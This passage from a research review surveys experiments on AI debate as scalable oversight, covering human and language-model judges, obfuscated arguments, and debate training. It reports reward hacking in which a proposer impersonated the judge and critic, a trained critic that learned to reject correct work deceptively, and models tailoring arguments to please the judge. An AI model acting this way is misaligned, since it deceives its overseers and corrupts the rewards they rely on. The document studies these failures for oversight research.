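*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) looked for obfuscated arguments in a different setting and did not find them to be a significant problem. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

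Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Baseline accuracy was close to 50%, because the stories were invented and the judges nearly always started with no opinion. If they had learned nothing from the 154 debates, they would have been wrong in about 77 of them, but they were wrong in only about 24.

Michael and colleagues sorted these mistakes by cause, often assigning several causes to one debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round. The cause closest to obfuscation, that even an attentive judge would find the debate hard to follow, applied to one debate (4%).

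The consultancies went wrong for a different reason. In 52% of the mistaken ones, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants persuaded the judge of the false answer 40% of the time, and the overall accuracy implies that honest ones persuaded the judge of the true answer about 88% of the time. These rates add up to 1.28, whereas erasure would give 1, so the consultants steered the judges to some extent. Judges also had to state probabilities, and were penalized most for confident errors. After a small penalty for length, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer 50% at the start than by going through a consultancy.

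The choice of questions probably explains why obfuscation was so rare. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, and that was usually enough, so most true answers had a short case the judge could check. Michael and colleagues note that the physics debates were not grounded in quoted evidence in this way and used tricky questions to probe the limits of the method. They also accept that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies or given up too easily.

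They expected that some questions would produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and hoped those debates would end in a stalemate rather than a confident mistake. As a fallback, they suggested deciding a debate only when one side has positively proved its case, much like the 50-50 rule of Bowman, a co-author of the study. That requires judges to know when they are unsure, but judges who reported at least 95% confidence after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

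### When arguments make no difference

Two earlier experiments on similar stories found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each with quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the whole story. On questions where the wrong answer was most tempting by both of the researchers' criteria, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added.

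Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, gave 16 selected judges more time and let them abstain. They also varied the reward for abstaining. At first it paid to abstain below 60% confidence, and later below 75%. These are the judges' final answers:

| Reward for abstaining | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
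|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Erasure predicts unchanged accuracy, which is consistent with these results, but other explanations fit them too. The simplest is that people ignored the arguments, since they could consult the story instead. In a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 of 91 workers said they had chosen to disregard the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

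Opposite effects on accuracy can also cancel. In the single-turn experiment, every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of workers who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points. This small effect did not change average accuracy because arguments for wrong answers were no longer than arguments for right ones. Accuracy would have fallen if debaters had been able to write longer arguments only for wrong answers.

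The two-turn results hint that the arguments misled judges rather than only leaving them uninformed. When abstaining brought little reward, wrong answers rose from 17.5% to 20.7%. That would not happen if the arguments had left judges' views unchanged, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the reward for abstaining was larger, wrong answers did not rise, and the arguments, if they had any effect, made judges abstain slightly more. A judge who abstains by default may therefore give fewer right answers after reading confusing arguments without giving more wrong ones. Neither experiment recorded what each judge believed before reading the quotations and arguments, so the errors cannot be sorted by the judge's initial belief.

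### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recorded judges' answers before and after a debate or a consultancy. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who were asked whether specific claims about the disease were true. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with access to reference sources. The last two columns below give the share of all sessions in which the judge changed from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Some of these shares are calculated from the other published figures.

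| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so these judges did not just return to their priors. Nearly a third of the wrong verdicts after a debate came from judges who had been right beforehand, an error that judges would not make if they only returned to their priors. The rest came from judges who had already been wrong before the debate.

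The consultancies indicate roughly how much of this was steering. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 51% ended up wrong. When the consultant argued for it, 10% still ended up wrong, so people seem to change their minds about that often for no good reason. In debates, where one side argued for the false answer and the other against it, about 15% of judges who began with the right answer ended up wrong. The honest debater seems to have prevented most of the harm a dishonest speaker does alone, at least when neither debater was trained to mislead the judge.

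A lone dishonest consultant misled mainstream judges more often than sceptics. Among judges who started with the right answer, 61% of mainstream judges abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. But the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about judges whose initial beliefs are badly wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with about half the judges starting, by design, from a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Erasure would have left the debate group below 50%. The result is encouraging about honest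 evidence, but each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, too little for an argument of the size that Barnes and Christiano describe.

A persuasive style can also sway human judges when the argument contains no hidden flaw. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated first impressions. Sometimes they rewrote the side accusing the true culprit, and sometimes the other side. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. This effect is small, and it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of style, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models.

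Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in the same two, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

### Why later experiments could have missed the problem

In the discussion under his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving complained about weak experiments, probably partly because of their sample size. If obfuscated arguments lowered accuracy from 84% to 79%, researchers would need about 940 debates with such arguments and 940 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates in total.

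More debates of the same kind would not help much, though, if their questions rarely allow obfuscation. A few quotations can settle a question about a story, and nobody in the later experiments told the dishonest side to build arguments with an untraceable flaw.

In the same discussion, Barnes asked for better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a demanding standard of success, that the judge gets the right answer "with very high reliability". She argued that beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. None of the later studies reached the 90% target of the physics debates. Michael and colleagues came closest at 84%, on questions for which they estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%. But a high standard alone cannot show whether obfuscated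 arguments mislead the judge or only leave the judge uninformed.

Barnes also acknowledged that her debates may have made the problem look worse than it is. She wrote that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

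## What tests with language-model judges show

Most of the larger debate experiments use language models as judges because a model can judge thousands of debates quickly and cheaply. In the experiments described here, the debaters only follow a prompt and have not been trained against the judge. Their developers have usually trained them to be honest, which may make them worse at defending false answers than a system trained to win.

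### Weak judges on code, logic and maths

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can tell when a stronger model's answer is wrong. A strong model, the proposer, proposes a solution to a problem. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the whole solution, so the debaters' only advantage is greater ability. On the logic problems, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

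The researchers compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In one, the closest thing to a baseline, the judge sees the proposer's answer but no arguments. In the other, a form of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer and no critic replies. The code problems came from programming contests and had hidden tests to check the solutions. The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce one more grid exactly. The team later added competition mathematics.

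Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by a measure called macro-F1 instead of accuracy. One-sided advice makes a judge more likely to agree with the adviser, and the proposers were right more often than not, so a judge who accepted nearly everything would still look fairly accurate. Accuracy also hides the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

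| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Accuracy | F1 for right answers | F1 for wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one-sided advice | 68 | 28 | 70% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| After hearing a critic | 50 | 10 | 70% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Both judges make 30 mistakes. The F1 score for right answers is twice the number the judge correctly accepted, divided by that doubled number plus the number of mistakes. For the first judge this is 136/(136 + 30), or 0.82. Its F1 score for wrong answers, calculated the same way from the number it correctly rejected, is 4/(4 + 30), or 0.12. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The type of mistake matters in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

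Macro-F1 is also biased, because it favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% of them at random scores 0.40. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, would give both judges 50%. By that measure, the three clear gains from debate on code and logic were still 13 to 14 percentage points.

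These are the macro-F1 scores for all eight pairings:

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
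| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. It clearly helped in three pairings, and perhaps in a fourth, compared with showing the judge the answer alone, which is the comparison that matters for erasure and steering. In maths, the proposer's defence of its own answer lowered every judge's score by 0.07 to 0.11. Adding a critic recovered more than the full loss in one pairing, about all of it in another, and less than half in the third. The loss under consultancy is a mild form of steering, because the judges accepted more wrong answers after the proposer argued for them. But the proposers chose these answers themselves, and nobody told them to mislead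 anyone.

### Judges who adopt the critic's opinion

Debate helped on code and logic when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that the judge had nearly always done some checking of its own in the three pairings where debate helped. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise just summarised what the critic said. Adding the critic hardly changed the judge's score, because this critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

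In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own score as a classifier. The judges seem to have improved mainly by adopting the opinion of a critic that was usually right. When the critic was wrong, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Some of that drop probably occurred because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder. A dishonest critic might easily steer a judge that relies on it this much, but the experiment didn't test this, because each critic chose its own side.

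The critic's effect also depended on whether the judge initially accepted or rejected too many answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many when they saw only the solution, and the critic's opening statement cut their acceptance of wrong answers by 21 and 35 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 initially rejected too many. With a critic, it improved overall, accepting 33 points more of the right answers but also about 9 points more of the wrong ones.

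Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who also read the later speeches gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Further rounds may matter more in training, where *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit for a weaker judge. In a few of the cases where the verdict changed, the proposer and critic had both correctly said that a solution worked, but the Qwen judge, after reading the full debate, invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it. These errors are neither erasure nor steering, since no debater was arguing for the wrong verdict.

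How much debate helps depends heavily on the judge. On code, when the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debating model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, because the stronger judge needed little help. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also halved the lead, to 0.07. Debate scores barely changed in either case.

Elasky and colleagues write that the obfuscation problem does not directly apply to their protocol. No model has to defend an answer it believes is false, and a critic that cannot see an error can simply agree. A critic that suspects an error but cannot locate it can also say "wrong", and the judge may believe it. The study therefore shows when a weak judge benefits from a second opinion, but not what happens when one side deliberately makes its errors hard to find.

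### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the dishonest debater an obfuscated argument and record what the judge believed before and after reading it. Searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this research appears, found no such experiment.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) comes closest to providing suitable material for testing obfuscation. It contains problems with expert-validated correct solutions and flawed solutions whose errors are marked and described. Researchers can use the annotations to check whether a critic found the actual mistake or only guessed that there was one. But someone had to find these errors to annotate them, and finding the error in an obfuscated argument would take too much work. To test obfuscation with this collection, researchers would have to select the flaws that their own debaters can't find, or bury the known ones in much longer arguments.

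Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. It is about how well models argue for true and false answers, and which judges they can persuade.

### Persuasive debaters in 2024

Under the theory of unequal persuasiveness, a judge who takes arguments at face value will move towards whichever side argues better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether judges moved towards the correct side. The debaters had read a story that the judges had not, as in the human debates of Michael and colleagues. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time, respectively.

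The researchers also held a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and more persuasive models had a larger advantage. Some versions submitted the best of several drafts, which resembles training, but the choice of underlying model made the most difference. In consultancy, by contrast, dishonest consultants gained more than honest ones as consultants became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy fell. Whether greater persuasive skill helps the judge find the correct answer therefore seems to depend on having an opponent, at least when both sides can quote from a text.

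We cannot tell from the 76% average whether the judge was misled or uninformed in the debates it got wrong. It would have been right about 76% of the time if 47% of the debates had told it nothing and the rest had led it to the truth, or if dishonest debaters had misled it in 24% of the debates and it had found the truth in the rest. Sorting the errors by the judge's prior would hardly help, because that prior was close to a coin toss.

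In the same experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues attribute this to free argument, which makes the wrong answer easier to defend. They also found that the judge preferred longer arguments, even when they were of lower quality, so they had to impose a word limit. If true claims often have short arguments, a long argument is mild evidence against a claim, so an ideal judge would have the opposite preference. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds.

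The order of the answers could also change the verdict. When Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same arguments with the two answers swapped, it sometimes reversed its verdict. In some of these cases, GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident both times. The researchers therefore had the judge evaluate every debate in both orders and averaged the results.

### When the judge can see everything

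*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined whether these results depended on the hidden story. The researchers used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate improved on the judge's unaided answers for every judge but the weakest, Gemma 7B. Where nothing was hidden, the results were much less favourable:

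| Judge, with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate thus lowered the accuracy of two of the four judges below their baseline, which would not happen if the arguments had only left them uninformed. It is unclear whether the arguments steered these judges toward wrong answers or merely confused them, because the published averages are not broken down by the judge's initial answer. The correct side was still more persuasive, but on these questions its advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became stronger.

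The results were more informative when one debater chose which answer to defend. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions that involved neither images nor an article hidden from the judge. When it chose wrongly and had no opponent, the judge usually accepted its answer. With an opponent, the judge rejected far more of these wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

In this study, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debates where both debaters spoke at the same time and debates where the second could read the first's statement before replying. However, judges often favoured an answer because of its position on the page, and more so in debates than when they answered directly.

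*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concluded that, in general, debate without hidden information does not significantly outperform asking a weak judge directly. Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings are exceptions, but in those tests the judge had to check a finished solution rather than choose between two answers.

### What newer models show about the judge's prior

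*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeated its human experiment with newer models as judges, keeping the same debaters and topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again afterwards:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
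| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, ended up close to random guessing, so confusion may explain its result better than being steered toward wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could easily be due to chance, but it is large enough to be worrying if real, because the debates were short and the debaters had not been trained to deceive a judge.

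The researchers then told some judges in the prompt to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. For Claude Sonnet 4, this produced a pattern that neither erasure nor steering predicts:

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

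A single consultant, who argued for the truth half the time and for the falsehood the other half, steered some judges in each group away from the belief they had been given. After a debate, both groups moved slightly further towards that belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the same pattern in panels of three such judges, where the share of right answers rose from 91% to 97% among those given the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those given the false one. The judges appear to have taken from the debate whatever supported their existing view.

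Such a judge does worse than one that returns to its prior. If its prior is wrong, a debate makes it more wrong without either debater persuading it. But being told to believe something is not quite the same as believing it, and a model may stick to the belief because it was instructed to. The effect also varies between models. Among judges given the false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% right to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%.

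Discussion among judges could favor the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time but gave up the wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored the right answer. Copies of one model may share the weaknesses that make a wrong answer attractive.

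### Arguing for what one believes

Debaters also have beliefs, or at least stable answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers stayed the same. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own earlier answers.

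This helps the truth only if the debaters know the truth, because a model that holds a false view would have the same advantage when defending it. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the study could not measure accuracy or show whether the wrong side gained. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so a judge that rewards those qualities could favour a debater arguing against its own view.

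The judge's own leanings probably mattered more than who was debating. For each question, the models held 12 simultaneous debates, with different models on each side, and the judge read each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. Across these 24 verdicts, it chose the same position about 85% of the time. A judge left uninformed by the debates would behave much as this one did, although one position may also have been easier to defend. Speaking order mattered in sequential debates, where the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the pairings. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone with views opposed to the debater's and let the debater pick its side. The models often argued for the position they expected the judge to like instead of their own.

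*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which models tried to persuade people. The models argued for true and false answers with equal success when the listener was unsure. Falsehoods did relatively worse only against listeners who were already confident of the truth. Such listeners were uncommon, since people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The advantage of truth was also smaller for models than for human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. The models had no opponent, so these conversations resemble consultancy more than debate.

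### Why a lost debate is weak evidence of obfuscation

Most cases in these experiments where the judge accepts a wrong answer have simpler explanations than an obfuscated argument. An argument is obfuscated only if an opponent who knows that its conclusion is false still cannot find the flaw with a feasible amount of work, so a wrong verdict alone does not show that the dishonest side had one.

Often the opponent did not know that anything was wrong. In Elasky and colleagues' study, most of the critics' mistakes came from endorsing wrong answers. In other cases the opponent knew the right answer but argued for it badly. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly, and the most common cause was that the correct side had argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations. The story probably contained better evidence. Judges can also ignore a good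 objection, as the gpt-oss judge might easily have done when it stopped checking.

Style can sway a language model even when the evidence stays the same. Liu and colleagues kept revising one side's speeches in their detective debates until each rewrite swayed at least one model. They succeeded with all 64 versions, some of which relied on ordinary fallacies such as the false dilemma. An opponent could have pointed out a false dilemma, but the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged.

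Giving the critic more computation would help to separate these cases. Suppose a judge accepts 40 wrong answers after debates. In 25 of the debates, the critic also rated the answer correct. In the other 15, it rated the answer wrong but did not identify the error. With ten times as much computation, it finds 12 of those 15 errors. Only the remaining three debates are then candidates for obfuscation, and a better critic might find those errors too.

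A correct verdict doesn't show that obfuscation is harmless. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before it read any debate, so it would have been right just as often if obfuscation had made every debate uninformative.

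## What happens when debaters are trained against the judge

Researchers use debate mainly to produce training rewards, and over thousands of debates the debaters adapt to whatever earns a reward. The judge usually stays fixed, so its expectations about the debaters become outdated. Debate is guaranteed not to lower a judge's average accuracy only if the judge knows the debaters' strategies, and a fixed judge knows them less and less as training continues. A trick that works on the judge once will keep working, and training makes the debaters use it more often.

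Training also changes what counts as success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, would keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Wrong verdicts then do harm only if they train the proposer to give worse answers.

### Useless rewards and misleading rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earned more than the average more likely. Suppose the proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. What it learns then depends on whether the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Here are four possible judges, each assessing 100 answers of which 70 are correct:

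| Judge | Correct answers accepted, of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Right verdicts, of 100 | Average reward for a correct answer minus that for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 63 | 12 | 81 | 0.5 |
| Harsh | 28 | 3 | 55 | 0.3 |
| Useless | 63 | 27 | 66 | 0 |
| Misleading | 56 | 27 | 59 | −0.1 |

The harsh judge gives the fewest correct verdicts, but the proposer still learns to answer correctly when trained with it, unlike with the useless and misleading judges. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise says that the trained answers can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as its signal is informative on average.

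Erasure tends to make the reward useless. If every debate returns the judge to the same prior, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the model's accuracy stays the same or drifts. If the prior favours some answers, the model learns to agree with the judge. Steering the judge towards false answers makes the reward misleading, so the model becomes less accurate the longer it trains. This is harder to notice because the rewards rise as they would if training were going well.

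Steering the judge can also make the reward useless. If a critic persuades the judge to reject all eight attempts at a problem, the correct attempts earn no more than the wrong ones, so the proposer learns nothing from that problem.

### Training with assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters could help a judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used questions about stories that the judge could not read, and assigned each debater a side. For each turn, they sampled two speeches from a small Llama model and trained it towards the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. During training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the debaters came to quote nearly twice as many words from the story.

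The same kind of training without an opponent made the consultant more persuasive for both true and false answers, but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and 50% of the time at the end. If the judge's accuracy stayed at the 68% it averaged over the training, the share of true answers it accepted rose from about 54% to 68%, and the share of false answers it accepted rose from about 18% to 32%.

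These debates provide little evidence about obfuscation, which works by defeating refutation, because Arnesen and colleagues found hardly any sign that refutation mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two speeches written independently. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment also could not show whether training would improve the answers a model chooses for itself.

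### A critic that learned to attack everything

In July 2026, researchers published an experiment in which the proposer chose its own answer. They trained one model, Qwen3-30B, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In the shorter debates, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. In the longer ones, the proposer then defended its solution and the critic replied again. They used two judges, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Qwen3-30B itself. For comparison, they also trained the proposer without a critic and, separately, on the known answers without a judge.

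The proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the known answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by calling it an incomplete proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the proposal looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

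Here the critic was steering the judge towards rejection. Erasure would have left the stronger judge close to its initial view, which was nearly always right, so the judge would have kept accepting most correct proposals. The critic's attacks were what Demski calls pseudo-defeaters, wrong replies that convince the judge. They did not need a flaw that nobody could find, since a correct proposal has no flaw that changes the answer. The critic also had the last speaker's advantage that Kovařík and Carey describe.

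The proposals could still improve because the judge had become more like the harsh judge in the table than the misleading one. A correct solution probably still had a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one, even if the judge was likely to reject both. The judge also increasingly erred by rejecting correct answers, which does less harm in training than accepting wrong ones.

The experiment was small. The researchers published only one random seed for each arrangement, and they acknowledged working harder on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic. The finding of spurious criticism is better supported, because it appeared with both judges and follows from the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no reward for honesty and speaks last.

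### Training with a critic and without one

Google DeepMind's experiment, published in August 2026, gave a more favourable result. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from another model's scores. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fixed judge and assessed each answer eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. This kind of training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

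These are the results on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | The judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls | Steadily less informative |
| Judge, after a critic's reply | 74.7% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's scores alone and training on the known answers. The gain of two points is small, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* puts more weight on accuracy holding steady. That matters when nobody knows the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Slower learning may explain part of the difference, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and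 used only about half of each batch to train the proposer.

They scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the judge accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, zero when the shares are equal, and negative when the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong ones, so it distinguishes useless rewards from misleading ones. In the first table, it is 0.53 for the lenient judge, 0.30 for the harsh judge, 0 for the useless judge and −0.12 for the misleading judge.

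Without a critic, the judge came to accept more wrong answers. The proposer learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its answers contained this impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar problem when a language model trains against its own judgments.

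In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either typed or still waiting, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders, and added that the critic could find no flaws. It wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. Letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so the correct number is 704. The judge accepted 128, but the argument was not obfuscated, because a critic could have explained the mistake in a sentence.

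The reward rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the reward had become misleading for at least some problems. An uninformative reward could also have let accuracy fall, since nothing would then preserve the model's skill at mathematics. But that alone would not explain why nearly every answer came to contain the same trick.

Tricks like this may also generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas the mathematics differs.

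### Why the critic needed a word limit

The proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge when a critic was present. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Even in runs where the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because only rejections earned it a reward.

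These attacks usually did not mislead the judge. For example, when the critic objected to a correct solution to a geometric sequence problem, the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The judge's prompt included a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The judge therefore had some information about the debaters' strategies, but it could not learn more as those strategies changed.

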